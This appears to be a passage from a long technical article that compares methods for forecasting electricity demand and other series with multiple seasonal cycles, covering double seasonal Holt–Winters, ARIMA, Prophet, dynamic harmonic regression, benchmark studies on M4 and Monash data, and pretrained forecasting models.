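This is yesterday's demand plus the change between the same two days last week. If demand at nine in the morning was 40,000 megawatts this Friday, 39,500 last Friday and 32,500 last Saturday, the forecast for this Saturday is 33,000. A model with only a daily period cannot predict that drop, which was the main weakness of auto.arima() with $m = 24$ on hourly data.

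Taylor and colleagues chose the orders by hand. They examined each series' correlation with its own past at different lags, fitted a model, checked the errors for remaining correlation, and compared many candidates using the BIC. They chose ARIMA$(2,0,1)(2,0,1)_{48}(1,0,2)_{336}$ for England and Wales and the larger ARIMA$(3,0,3)(3,0,3)_{24}(3,0,3)_{168}$ for Rio, where polynomials of order two left correlated errors. In the England and Wales model, the weekly coefficient is 0.97 and the daily ones are 1.04 and −0.09, so its forecasts stay close to the simple rule above, with corrections for recent errors.

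Letting each of the six orders in these models run from 0 to 3 gives 4,096 combinations, which a stepwise search could handle in principle. R's auto.arima() function can't run that search because it accepts only one seasonal period. The England and Wales model also includes an error from 672 half-hours earlier, well beyond the 350 lags that R's basic ARIMA function allows. Taylor and colleagues consider the identification process impractical in a system that forecasts continuously, so the analyst chooses the model beforehand and the system keeps it.

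Their decision not to difference the data is open to question. They report that models without differencing had better BIC values, but an information criterion can't determine whether to difference. With a seasonal pattern this strong, auto.arima() would almost certainly have taken a seasonal difference. The choice probably matters little for forecasts up to a day ahead, because a weekly coefficient of 0.97 is already close to a weekly difference.

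### The simpler method won

The 2003 study used half-hourly demand in England and Wales, and Taylor and colleagues followed it with longer series:

| | 2003 study | England and Wales | Rio de Janeiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | half hour | half hour | hour |
| Dates | 5 June to 27 August 2000 | 27 March to 22 October 2000 | 5 May to 30 November 1996 |
| Weeks for fitting | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Weeks for testing | 4 | 10 | 10 |
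| Longest horizon | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

In the first test, double seasonal Holt–Winters forecast more accurately than ordinary Holt–Winters and the double seasonal ARIMA model. The second test compared six methods, including a neural network and a regression on principal components (a few typical patterns that summarise the series). The principal components method did well, but exponential smoothing was best overall.

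Exponential smoothing needed almost no expert work, unlike the ARIMA models. Taylor and colleagues count this in its favour, noting that apart from the seasonal periods "there is no model specification involved". The neural network also needed a good deal of work. They had to choose its inputs, the number of hidden units and two penalties against overfitting, and they found no consensus in the literature on how to design such a network. The final version for Rio had 12 hidden units, and its inputs were 16 past values, from one hour to two weeks back.

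So the result doesn't support the idea that an analyst's attention to each series improves forecasts, but it doesn't favour general-purpose automation either. Taylor designed double seasonal Holt–Winters for this kind of series, deciding in advance that there would be two cycles, that they would combine multiplicatively, and that the latest error would carry over. The analyst's work went into designing the method rather than specifying a model for each series. Taylor also took part in both tests, and a method's inventor usually knows how to get good results from it.

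The tests avoided conditions that are hard for methods without outside information. Taylor and colleagues smoothed out bank holidays and other special days before fitting or evaluating any method, reasoning that such methods can't forecast them and that operators usually step in on those days. This is reasonable for comparing the methods, but it removes the days when an analyst's knowledge helps most. The four test weeks of the 2003 study all fall between 31 July and 27 August, when British homes need little heating.

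### How much the latest error is worth

The term $\varphi^h e_t$ is important at short horizons. Van de Ruitenbeek found strong correlation between successive errors when fitting the Holt–Winters methods without it. If demand in England and Wales is 500 megawatts above the latest forecast, the term adds 490 megawatts to the forecast for the next half hour and 190 to the forecast for the same time tomorrow.

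The fitted values of $\varphi$ allow a rough estimate of the gain. If the errors of the unadjusted forecast fade by the factor $\varphi$ at each step, apart from new random shocks, the adjustment reduces the typical error $h$ steps ahead by $1 - \sqrt{1-\varphi^{2h}}$:

| Horizon | England and Wales | Rio de Janeiro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 72% | 53% |
| 6 hours | 38% | 11% |
| 24 hours | 7% | under 1% |

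These figures compare the fitted model with the same model with the term switched off. A model fitted without the term would do better than the switched-off version, because $\alpha$ would rise and the level would respond more to recent errors. The very low values of $\alpha$ in the fitted models confirm that the term and the level smoothing overlap. Taylor and colleagues note that the adjustment makes smoothing the level largely redundant.

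How the program estimates $\varphi$ therefore matters. Early users in the 1970s fitted the smoothing parameters first and corrected the errors afterwards, when the level had already absorbed much of the persistence and some noise. Fitting everything in one stage, as Taylor did, lets the level move slowly while $\varphi$ accounts for temporary deviations such as a cold morning.

Van de Ruitenbeek also fitted three Fourier models to the 12 weeks of data from the 2003 study: a plain series, a series with a correction for correlated errors, and a combination of Fourier terms with an ARIMA model. The combination was nearly as accurate as the Holt–Winters and ARIMA methods. The thesis's ARIMA model had only a weekly season, so this result doesn't show how the combination compares with Taylor's double seasonal ARIMA model. But it suggests that a few Fourier terms lose little accuracy compared with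 384 seasonal indices, provided that another part of the model corrects for recent errors.

### Dynamic harmonic regression

That combination is called dynamic harmonic regression. Unlike the Holt–Winters methods, it can easily include weather and holidays. The example in OTexts' *12.1 Complex seasonality* uses three years of half-hourly demand in Victoria, from 2012 to 2014, and temperatures in Melbourne, the state's largest city:

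$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_t + \beta_2 \max(x_t, 18) + \beta_3 w_t + \sum_{i=1}^{3} S^{(i)}_t + \eta_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the temperature in degrees Celsius, and $w_t$ is 1 on working days and 0 at weekends and on public holidays. The three seasonal components are Fourier series for the day, week and year. The last term, $\eta_t$, is the regression error, which follows an ARIMA model rather than being white noise as in an ordinary regression.

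The two temperature terms let demand rise in both cold and hot weather. The slope is $\beta_1$ below 18 degrees, where $\max(x_t, 18)$ is constant, and $\beta_1 + \beta_2$ above it. If $\beta_1 = -40$ and $\beta_2 = 150$, each degree below 18 adds 40 megawatt-hours to half-hourly demand for heating, and each degree above it adds 110 for cooling.

Unlike the five smooth weekly harmonics, the working-day variable can lower predicted demand abruptly at midnight, and it treats a public holiday on a Wednesday as a day off. But it lowers demand by the same amount at every hour, so the model can change the shape of the daily curve at weekends only to a limited extent.

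The program forecasts demand by calculating the regression part for each future half hour and adding a forecast of $\eta_t$. With the simplest ARIMA model, which has one autoregressive term, the forecast of $\eta_t$ is $\varphi^h$ times the latest regression error. This has the same form as Taylor's adjustment. Dynamic harmonic regression generalises the adjustment by using the data to choose how many past values and past errors to include.

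### What the analyst decides and what the program decides

The program's share of the decisions is small:

| Part of the Victorian model | Form | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Periods | analyst: day, week, year | – |
| Seasonal detail | analyst: 10, 5 and 3 harmonics | estimated: 36 coefficients |
| Temperature | analyst: two straight lines meeting at 18 degrees | estimated: 2 slopes |
| Holidays and weekends | analyst: one working-day variable | estimated: 1 effect |
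| Trend | analyst: none | – |
| Differences and seasonal ARIMA terms | analyst: none | – |
| Short-term errors | AICc search over $p$ and $q$ | estimated |

The automatic search chooses two numbers instead of the six in a full auto.arima() run. If each can range from 0 to 5, there are 36 combinations. The analyst rules out differencing and seasonal ARIMA terms because the regression is supposed to account for the cycles and any lasting changes in demand.

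An analyst could also use the AICc to choose the number of harmonics automatically. A program would fit the model for each combination of daily, weekly and yearly harmonics, selecting an ARIMA model for the errors each time, and keep the combination with the lowest AICc. Allowing up to ten daily, five weekly and five yearly harmonics gives 250 combinations, so a practical program would probably change one number at a time, as TBATS does.

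The size of the data suggests why the AICc tends to select too many harmonics when the period is long. Three years contain 52,608 half hours, and each extra harmonic adds 4 points to the AICc penalty. Adding one therefore improves the AICc if it reduces the squared one-step errors by just 4/52,608, or less than a hundredth of one per cent. A yearly harmonic can do that by fitting a few unusual weeks, since each week contributes 336 observations, even though the data contain only three yearly cycles. The AICc would account for this if the ARIMA errors described the persistence of unusual weather perfectly, but they seldom do.

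Fixing the numbers of harmonics at 10, 5 and 3 may do little harm if they are roughly right. This is most plausible for the daily pattern, which repeats more than a thousand times in the data. It is less plausible for the yearly pattern, because three harmonics produce waves no shorter than four months and can't follow the fall in demand around Christmas. The working-day variable covers Christmas Day itself, but not the quiet working days around it.

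OTexts calls the result "a crude model for a complicated process", and its residuals still contain a lot of information. This may be partly because the model gives temperature the same effect at three in the morning as at six in the evening. It also gives the third hot day in a row the same effect as the first, although buildings have warmed up by then. OTexts points to more elaborate versions by Hyndman and Fan (2010) and Fan and Hyndman (2012), which forecast much better without adding automation. The best hand-specified models of electricity demand are therefore considerably stronger than the textbook example, so a program that beats the example may still be worse than they are.

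The seasonal shape is also fixed. *12.1 Weekly, daily and sub-daily data*, from an earlier edition of the same textbook, recommends TBATS instead when the seasonal pattern changes over time.

### The same terms in Prophet

The textbook also fits Prophet to the Victorian data, and *Chapter 12 Advanced forecasting methods*, a reader's worked notes, reproduces the code. The model uses the same two temperature terms and working-day variable, and again has 10 daily, 5 weekly and 3 yearly harmonics. These choices are specified by hand, since Prophet's defaults would have been 4 daily, 3 weekly and 10 yearly harmonics, with no temperature or holiday terms.

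With the same external variables and harmonics, Prophet differs mainly in adding a piecewise linear trend and treating $\eta_t$ as independent noise.

The trend has little effect on the example's forecasts, which cover only the first two days of 2015. A slope of 1 megawatt-hour a day would change them by at most 2 megawatt-hours. It would change a forecast for a year ahead by 365 megawatt-hours, and there is no good reason to expect demand to keep following the line fitted to the last seven months of 2014. The dynamic harmonic regression has no trend, and its forecasts return to the overall level of the three years, which is the more cautious assumption unless demand has shifted permanently.

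Prophet has no ARIMA model for its errors, which matters most in the first hours of the forecast, as in the PJM demonstration. Extra weather and calendar terms can't solve this, because the Victorian regression has the same terms and still leaves structure in its residuals, even after its ARIMA model absorbs some of it. Prophet's residuals also contain the short-term persistence that the ARIMA terms would have captured.

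However, Prophet requires less computation. It fits one penalised regression, while the ARIMA search fits a model to all 52,608 half hours for each pair of orders it tries, estimating about 40 regression coefficients each time. For a firm with thousands of such series, that difference could be reason enough to choose Prophet.

The example compares how two models describe the Victorian demand data, but it does not measure a difference in their accuracy. Both sets of forecasts begin where the data end, so there is no actual demand to score them against. Both also assume that the temperatures of the last two days of 2014 will repeat.

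The same notes do contain an accuracy table, for quarterly cement production in Australia. The models used data from 1988 to 2007 and forecast the next ten quarters:

| | MASE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.27 | 216 | 8.7% |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.30 | 222 | 8.9% |
| Prophet, season specified by the user | 1.46 | 247 | 9.8% |

The ARIMA and exponential smoothing models were selected automatically, while the user gave Prophet a period of 4, two harmonics and a multiplicative season, which reverses the usual roles. All three cement forecasts were too high for a period that includes the 2008 financial crisis, so most of their error is unrelated to how they handle seasonality. Ten errors from one origin in a series with a single cycle are weak evidence about electricity demand, but they show that specifying terms by hand doesn't guarantee an advantage.

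### Separating the weather from the seasons

When a hand-specified model of demand beats an automatic one, the analyst may have described the cycles better or may simply have included temperature data. The second advantage is not unique to hand-specified models, because an automatic procedure that accepts outside variables can use temperature too.

A fair test needs four models instead of two. Suppose the unavoidable errors in a demand forecast have a standard deviation of 300 megawatts. Poor seasonal terms add independent errors of 400, and ignoring unusual weather adds another 400. Using temperature forecasts reduces the weather part to 200, because those forecasts are imperfect. Independent errors add up in squares, so the RMSEs are:

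| | Without temperature | With forecast temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Poor seasonal terms | 640 | 539 |
| Good seasonal terms | 500 | 361 |

Comparing only the two extremes shows that the hand-specified model reduces the error by 44%, but not why. Even with all four figures, the reduction attributed to each change depends on the order of the steps. Adding temperature reduces the error by 102 megawatts if the analyst does it first, and by 139 if the analyst improves the seasonal terms first. The reductions in squared error are the same in either order. Of the total reduction of 280,000, better seasonal terms account for 160,000 and temperature for 120,000.

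Many analysts test models with the temperatures that actually occurred, which no forecaster could have known in advance. In this example, that would cut the error of the model with good seasonal terms from 500 to 300 megawatts, a 40% reduction from including temperature, compared with the 28% available in practice. OTexts suggests using a meteorological forecast for horizons of up to a week, or working through several possible temperature patterns.

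Adding temperature to a demand model improves the forecast only to the extent that the day is warmer or colder than normal for the time of year. Without temperature, the model's yearly cycle already includes the average effect of winter, and its daily cycle includes the average difference between night and afternoon. Once temperature is added, it accounts for part of what those cycles captured.

None of the methods Taylor compared used weather, so his comparisons belong in the left-hand column of such a table. The advantage of double seasonal Holt–Winters over its rivals must therefore come from how it handles the cycles and recent errors. Both Victorian models use temperature and belong in the right-hand column, so neither case measures how much weather data improves the forecasts.

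According to Taylor and colleagues, forecasters normally use models without weather up to about six hours ahead, and weather becomes critical beyond a day. The correction for recent errors helps explain this. Once a cold front has raised demand, the latest error reflects the increase, and the correction raises the forecasts for the next few hours. A front that will arrive tomorrow has not yet affected demand, so the model needs a weather forecast to account for it.

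Recent errors are thus a third possible source of any difference, and they complicate the comparisons that researchers still publish. *Comparing SARIMA and Prophet Models for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) compares a seasonal ARIMA model with Prophet. In their standard forms, the ARIMA model has one seasonal period and adjusts to recent errors, while Prophet has several seasonal cycles but makes no such adjustment. An hour ahead, the ARIMA model should have the advantage even if it ignores the weekly cycle. Two or three days ahead, a forecast made on a Thursday or Friday reaches the weekend, which Prophet's weekly cycle accounts for and an ARIMA model with only a daily period does not. To find out which description of the seasons is better, the analyst would have to add the same ARIMA errors to Prophet's curve, which would make it very close to dynamic harmonic regression.

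## Comparisons across many datasets

The tests on electricity demand in England, Rio and Victoria each use one series, so they can't show how often a procedure works. Larger comparisons run the same software on hundreds or thousands of series. Many use M4, a collection of 100,000 series from the competition that followed M3. Of these, 95,000 are monthly, quarterly or yearly and have at most one calendar cycle, while only 414 are hourly.

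With this mix of series, an overall score shows little about how well a program handles multiple seasonality. If a program cut its average error on the hourly series from 34% to 14%, its average error over all of M4 would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. The results are useful for comparing how programs handle multiple seasonality only if a study reports each frequency separately.

### M4 by frequency

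Bhatnagar, Kassianik and colleagues (2021), in *Merlion*, reported them in this way. Merlion is a forecasting library from the software company Salesforce. They ran ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Prophet with the same default settings on every series and made one set of forecasts for the end of each. Thirthapura Sreedhara and Vanschoren (2024), in *Can Time Series Forecasting Be Automated?*, later added naive forecasts for the same series. These are the average errors (sMAPE, in per cent):

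| M4 series | Number | Steps ahead | ARIMA | Exponential smoothing | Prophet | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 414 | 48 | 33.5 | 43.0 | 18.1 | 13.9 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 11.7 | 3.7 |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 20.0 | 9.2 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 17.7 | 14.3 | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 13.4 | 11.1 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 30.2 | 16.3 |

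Prophet beat ARIMA and exponential smoothing on hourly data and lost to both at every other frequency. Prophet modelled seasonal cycles in the hourly series, while the ARIMA model was non-seasonal and exponential smoothing apparently was too. Even so, Prophet was less accurate on these series than a naive forecast that repeated the last cycle.

On daily data, Prophet's error was almost four times ARIMA's. The naive forecast was off by less than 4%, so most of these series probably move slowly and have weak cycles. A forecast that starts from the latest value does well on such series, whereas Prophet's fitted curve may already miss the data on the first day of the forecast.

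The yearly result may also be due to Prophet's date rule, which switches on the yearly cycle for any series longer than two years, even one with a single observation per year. Such data contain no information about the pattern within a year, but Prophet still fits 20 coefficients for it.

### The cost of a missing period

Bhatnagar and colleagues then added a layer that looks for a seasonal period before fitting the model. It accepts a period $m$ if

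$$|r_m| > \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n}}\,\sqrt{1 + 2\,(r_1^2 + r_2^2 + \dots + r_{m-1}^2)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the correlation between the series and itself $i$ steps earlier, and $n$ is the number of observations. For ARIMA, the layer also chooses the number of differences and the other orders, much as auto.arima() does.

The threshold rises with the length of the period. For a pure daily wave and 1,000 hourly observations, it is about 0.30 for a 24-hour period and 0.80 for a 168-hour period. The condition as printed also ignores the sign of the correlation. A daily wave has a correlation close to −1 at a lag of 12 hours, half its cycle, so a 12-hour period would also pass the test. The test can confirm a sensible candidate period, but a program needs another rule to choose among several.

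The layer changed the average sMAPE as follows. The last three rows are Salesforce's internal collections of cloud-computing measurements.

| Collection | ARIMA | Exponential smoothing | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 hourly | 33.5 → 13.6 | 43.0 → 19.2 | 18.1 → 16.5 |
| M4 daily | 3.2 → 3.3 | 3.0 → 3.1 | 11.7 → 11.7 |
| M4 weekly | 9.3 → 8.3 | 9.0 → 9.3 | 20.0 → 20.0 |
| Cloud 1 (21 series) | 24.0 → 16.0 | 17.0 → 21.7 | 56.1 → 56.4 |
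| Cloud 2 (6 series) | 25.9 → 17.5 | 25.1 → 19.4 | 30.9 → 26.4 |
| Cloud 3 (4 series) | 5.9 → 3.4 | 3.6 → 3.2 | 72.6 → 69.3 |

Over all nine collections, the average improvement was 5.0 points for ARIMA, 3.0 for exponential smoothing and 1.0 for Prophet. These figures match an average that weights each collection equally. With that weighting, the 414 hourly series account for 44% of ARIMA's gain and 89% of exponential smoothing's. Most of Prophet's gain comes from ten cloud series. Bhatnagar and colleagues partly attribute Prophet's small improvement to the daily, weekly and yearly cycles it already included.

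ARIMA's gain doesn't measure the value of the period alone, because the layer also chose the orders. But the same search made almost no difference on daily data, so most of the 20-point gain on hourly data probably comes from the season. The naive forecast, which needs only the period, achieved nearly all of that gain, with 13.9% compared with 13.6% for the full procedure.

For a short forecast, a slightly wrong seasonal period is much better than none, but a false period can be worse than none. Suppose hourly demand follows a smooth daily wave that rises and falls by 1,000 megawatts around its average. A flat forecast at the average has an RMSE of about 710 megawatts. If the data end at the evening peak and the flat forecast stays at that level, the RMSE is about 1,220. Repeating the last 23 hours instead of 24 gives an RMSE of about 190 on the first day and 370 on the second, as the forecast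 drifts further out of step. Repeating the last 12 hours gives about 1,000, because the forecast puts the night's demand in the daytime. A false period may explain why the error of exponential smoothing rose by more than a quarter on the first cloud collection.

### The 2024 automation benchmark

Thirthapura Sreedhara and Vanschoren compared two Python tools, sktime and AutoGluon, on 38 collections of time series. They took individual methods from sktime, such as automatic ARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing and Prophet. AutoGluon trains many models, including neural networks, and combines their forecasts. They used default settings, allowed each method an hour per collection, and tested it on the last part of each series.

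AutoGluon ranked first, but the ranking excludes automatic ARIMA, Prophet, STL and Theta because each failed on too many collections. Automatic ARIMA exceeded the one-hour limit on all six hourly collections. This shows that it was too slow for those data, but not that its forecasts were worse.

Prophet finished four of the six hourly collections and beat the naive forecast on one, air quality in Beijing and London. Its MASE on pedestrian counts in Melbourne was 2.02, compared with 0.38 for the naive forecast. Commuters and weekend shoppers walk at different hours, so Prophet may again have done poorly because its default cycles cannot represent a daily curve that changes at weekends.

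The results for exponential smoothing seem to come from a configuration problem. Its sMAPE on M4's hourly series was 42.95%, the same figure that Bhatnagar and colleagues obtained before they added seasonality detection. The automatic version was hardly better, at 42.3%. Thirthapura Sreedhara and Vanschoren set the period only for methods that accept a particular argument, and these two seem to have run without a seasonal component.

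The *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021), the source of the 2024 benchmark's data, reports results for 366 monthly tourism series. Exponential smoothing with automatic selection has a mean absolute error of 2,005, compared with 2,537 for ARIMA and 5,302 for simple exponential smoothing, which does not model seasonality. In the 2024 benchmark, automatic exponential smoothing has the highest sMAPE of any method on the same collection, 37.4%, while automatic ARIMA has 21.3%. The order of the two procedures is reversed, most likely because one of them was run without the seasonal period.

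The weekly collections apparently had no declared season either, since STL failed on all of them, as it does when the period is 1. Prophet takes its yearly cycle from the dates, so it had an advantage if the history was long enough. On three years of weekly electricity consumption, its sMAPE was 10.4%, compared with 14.1% to 14.9% for the naive, ARIMA and exponential smoothing forecasts. The weekly solar power data cover only 2006, which is too short for Prophet to turn on the yearly cycle. Its error of 41.1% was the same as that of a straight line fitted to the data, and twice that of automatic exponential smoothing.

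Some rankings also reversed because of the error measure used. The naive forecast had the lowest average sMAPE on monthly data, 25.7% against 42.6% for AutoGluon, entirely because of a collection of car-part sales with many zeros. If the true value is zero, a forecast of zero is exactly right, but a forecast of 0.1 receives the maximum error of 200%. Without the car parts, AutoGluon leads with 15.6%, against 18.4% for the naive forecast.

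On the weekly solar data, AutoGluon and automatic exponential smoothing both have an sMAPE of 20.4%, but AutoGluon's MASE is 971 and automatic exponential smoothing's is 1.0. The two tools must have scaled the errors differently. The 971 alone puts AutoGluon far behind in the weekly MASE average, where the benchmark ranks automatic exponential smoothing first.

### Learning the cycles from many series

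A procedure can also learn seasonal patterns from a collection of series instead of needing a specified period for each one. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, compare "local" methods, which fit a separate model to each series, with "global" methods, which fit a single model to all of them. Their local methods were auto.arima(), ets(), Theta, TBATS and STL with an autoregressive model for the remainder. All of these required the seasonal periods in advance.

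The simplest global method is a linear regression on the last $p$ values:

$$\hat y_{i,t} = c + \phi_1 y_{i,t-1} + \phi_2 y_{i,t-2} + \dots + \phi_p y_{i,t-p}.$$

After scaling to make the series comparable, every series $i$ shares the same coefficients. The regression has no seasonal terms, but $\phi_{24}$ becomes large if demand at the same hour yesterday is a good predictor, as does $\phi_{168}$ if demand at the same hour last week is. For 370 electricity customers with three years of hourly data each, the regression has more than nine million observations to estimate 168 coefficients. Its accuracy improved quickly as $p$ approached 24 and again near 168.

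The user no longer declares the seasonal periods but still decides how many past values, $p$, the model uses. With $p = 100$, an hourly model can't use the value from a week earlier. On M4, this choice strongly affected the ranking. Restricted to 12 past values, one global regression for all the series had a one-step MASE of 0.93, much worse than the 0.76 of both auto.arima() and ets(). With a separate regression for each frequency and more past values, the global method beat the local ones at every frequency. That result is somewhat optimistic, because Montero-Manso and Hyndman plotted the test error for every value of $p$, whereas a forecaster has to choose one beforehand.

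Montero-Manso and Hyndman also compared the global method with weaker methods on hourly data outside M4. On the electricity and road traffic series, they compared it only with STL and Theta. For road traffic, the other local methods didn't finish in a reasonable time, even with each series cut to its last 600 hours. The comparison therefore doesn't show how auto.arima() or TBATS would have done on either collection.

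The *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* compares some of these methods on hourly data. On electricity, the mean absolute error was 537 for a global regression, 574 for TBATS, 846 for simple exponential smoothing with no seasonal component, and 868 for ARIMA with Fourier terms. The ARIMA result may reflect too few harmonics rather than a flaw in the method, given how well the hand-specified version describes Victorian demand. On traffic, TBATS also did worse than simple exponential smoothing, so neither TBATS nor ARIMA with Fourier terms is reliably good on data with several cycles.

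The automatic procedures are much closer in accuracy on series with a single seasonal cycle. On M4's monthly series, the archive lists errors of 564 for Theta, 575 for ARIMA and 583 for exponential smoothing. The gap is larger on yearly data, where ARIMA's error is 1,067 and Theta's is 891. ARIMA was also the least accurate of these methods on M3's yearly series, although the 2000 study of the M3 data had found it more accurate than exponential smoothing on those series. The archive averages unscaled errors, so series with large values dominate the averages.

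Later work has moved further towards global models, which are trained on all the series in a collection. In the 2024 benchmark, PatchTST, a neural network of this kind, had an sMAPE of 19.6% on hourly electricity, compared with 22.4% for the naive forecast. On M4's hourly series, both had an sMAPE of about 14%. More recent comparisons add pretrained models, which don't need to be trained on the collection.

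### Automatic and hand-specified models side by side

None of these benchmarks includes a model that an analyst specified for a particular series. Shapiro and Panvelwala (2026), in *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework*, compare both kinds on two daily series, retail sales and the share price of the carmaker Tesla. They forecast the whole of the last year from a single date. The RMSEs are on a logarithmic scale:

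| Model | Cycles included | Retail sales | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | week, year, US holidays | 0.121 | 0.098 |
| ARIMA, orders chosen by AIC | none | 0.274 | 0.064 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1), set by hand | none | 0.343 | 0.064 |
| ARIMA(2,1,2), set by hand | none | 0.350 | 0.064 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1)(1,1,1)₇, set by hand | week | 0.312 | – |

On retail sales, Prophet's typical error is about 13% and that of the automatic ARIMA about 32%. Retail sales have a weekly and a yearly cycle, and only the Prophet models included both. Without a yearly cycle, a forecast made at the end of December carries the winter level through the following summer, however well the software chooses the ARIMA orders. Shapiro and Panvelwala did not add yearly Fourier terms to the ARIMA models or use TBATS, either of which could have represented the yearly cycle.

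The ranking reverses for the share price, where Prophet's error is about 50% higher than ARIMA's. The price has no dependable weekly or yearly pattern. The ARIMA forecast stays close to the last price, while Prophet extends the latest trend and adds a yearly cycle.

The study is a weak test of automatic against manual selection. The automatic search beat all three hand-specified ARIMA models on retail sales, but (1,1,1) and (2,1,2) are conventional orders, not ones chosen by examining the series closely. The search also compared AIC values across different orders of differencing, which isn't valid.

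The reported significance is also weaker than it looks. Shapiro and Panvelwala use the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether two models' average losses differ by more than chance would explain, and find $p < 0.01$ in every comparison. Their code leaves the test's horizon at one step, which switches off the correction for correlated errors. The test therefore treats the errors from a single forecast date as independent, although one wrong level can affect all of them.

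Prophet's retail MAPE of 1.33% is a percentage of the logarithm of sales; in units sold, the average error is around 9%. The study describes Prophet's intervals as too narrow because they covered 83.8% of the outcomes instead of 95%, but its code left the interval setting at Prophet's default of 80%.

There are also reasons to doubt the data. The share prices run to 31 December 2024 but are listed as accessed on 15 December, and there is a price for every weekday in ten years, including days when the exchange was closed. The selected ARIMA models have orders of 3, although the printed search only goes up to 2. The retail result plausibly illustrates the effect of a missing yearly cycle, but its exact size is not very reliable.

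*Chapter 12 Advanced forecasting methods* compares forecasts of quarterly cement data, using the same single seasonal period for every method. The RMSEs were 216 for ARIMA, 222 for exponential smoothing and 247 for Prophet. Prophet's two harmonics can describe any quarterly pattern, so a lack of seasonal detail can't explain its higher error.

On average, the forecasts were too high by 161 for ARIMA, 171 for exponential smoothing and 175 for Prophet. Subtracting these averages leaves typical errors of about 144, 142 and 174. This reverses the order of ARIMA and exponential smoothing, so their ranking is not meaningful. Prophet still does worst, though this result is based on only ten quarters. Its errors are also the most persistent, with a correlation of 0.70 from one quarter to the next, compared with 0.39 for ARIMA.

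### How the design decides the ranking

The studies differ more in their set-up than in the methods they compare:

| Study | Periods supplied | Settings | More than one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | none at first for ARIMA and exponential smoothing, then detected; Prophet's own | defaults | hourly series |
| Montero-Manso and Hyndman | declared for local methods, none for global | automatic selection; every memory length for global | hourly and some daily series |
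| Thirthapura Sreedhara and Vanschoren | one for some methods, apparently none for exponential smoothing | mostly defaults | hourly and some daily series |
| Shapiro and Panvelwala | none or 7 for ARIMA; week and year for Prophet | defaults, plus holidays for Prophet | retail sales only |
| Cement test | 4 for all | automatic, except Prophet's season | no |

All five comparisons test each series from a single forecast date. Using many series only partly makes up for this, because one event can affect many of them at once. For example, the 321 hourly electricity series in the 2024 benchmark come from customers recorded over the same years. If the test week contains a public holiday, a method without holiday effects may forecast most of them badly.

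The ranking of methods can also depend on whether a study uses mean or median error. On M4's hourly series, after seasonality detection, Prophet had a lower mean error than exponential smoothing (16.5% versus 19.2%) but a higher median error (6.2% versus 5.3%). Exponential smoothing was better on a typical series but failed badly on some, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a few very bad forecasts would do.

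The length of the forecast matters too. In two of the cloud collections, Bhatnagar and colleagues trained the models on the first quarter of each series and forecast the other three quarters. Prophet extended its last slope across a period three times as long as the history, which may explain its error of 73%, compared with 4% for exponential smoothing.

### Should Prophet be judged by its defaults?

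The case for testing Prophet with its default settings is that a fully automatic system would use them. The functions auto.arima() and ets() are also run with their defaults, so adjusting only Prophet would give it information that the other methods lack. An analyst who tried several settings and reported the best result on the test data would also make Prophet look better than it is.

Taylor and Letham, however, meant Prophet's defaults as a starting point for an analyst. The defaults were designed for daily business data, which differ greatly from quarterly and yearly series, and few careful users would leave ten yearly harmonics in a model of annual data. A benchmark that does so tests the defaults outside their intended range. It also leaves out what a user would know about each series, because large collections seldom include such information.

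Better settings probably wouldn't overturn the results, though. Even with Merlion's detection layer, Prophet was less accurate than the naive forecast on hourly M4 data. In the cement test, Prophet had a suitable season and still came last. On M4's daily series, the likely problem is that Prophet's forecasts don't start from the latest observations, and changing the harmonics wouldn't correct that.

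Prophet's default settings are the right basis for judging it as an automatic procedure, and with them it does poorly on most of these collections. None of the five studies ran the experiment needed to judge it as an analyst's tool. In that experiment, one group of analysts would adjust Prophet using early forecast dates, fix their settings, and then forecast from later dates. Another group would do the same using ARIMA with Fourier terms, given the same holidays and the same amount of time.

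## Automatic ARIMA against pretrained models

The procedures compared so far estimate their coefficients from the series they forecast, or from a collection that includes it. A pretrained forecasting model skips this step because its developers have already trained it on other series. Google Research released one such model, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026. Jain and Sen (2026) report in *TimesFM-3* that the model has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion observations, some of them artificial.

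### From past values to quantiles

TimesFM-3 produces a forecast in these steps:

1. Rescale the values, so that a series in megawatts and a series in passengers cover a similar range.
2. Cut the history into patches of 32 consecutive observations, and turn each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers.
3. Pass the lists through 20 layers of attention. In the layers that work along the time axis, attention updates the list for each patch with a weighted average of the lists for that patch and earlier ones. The weights depend on what the patches contain. The other layers combine different series, if the user supplies more than one.
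4. Add empty patches for the future, and fill them all in during the same pass.
5. Return nine quantiles for each future step, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The median serves as the point forecast.

If the 90th percentile is right, actual demand falls below it nine times in ten. A network can learn such quantiles by minimising the quantile loss. For an actual value $y$ and a forecast $\hat y$ of quantile $q$, the loss is

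$$\rho_q = \begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y \ge \hat y\\ (1-q)(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y < \hat y. \end{cases}$$

With $q = 0.9$, a forecast that is 100 megawatts too low has a loss of 90 points, and one that is 100 megawatts too high has a loss of 10. The average loss is lowest when 90% of outcomes fall below the forecast. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) use this loss in *t0* to train t0-alpha, a similar but smaller model.

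The user doesn't supply a seasonal period, so the network has to infer the daily and weekly cycles from the values alone, using what it learned from other series. A patch of hourly data is 32 hours long, so neither a day nor a week is a whole number of patches. Monday at nine falls at the same place in a patch only once every 21 patches, or four weeks. To use last Monday's values, the network must match similar shapes that begin at different points in their patches.

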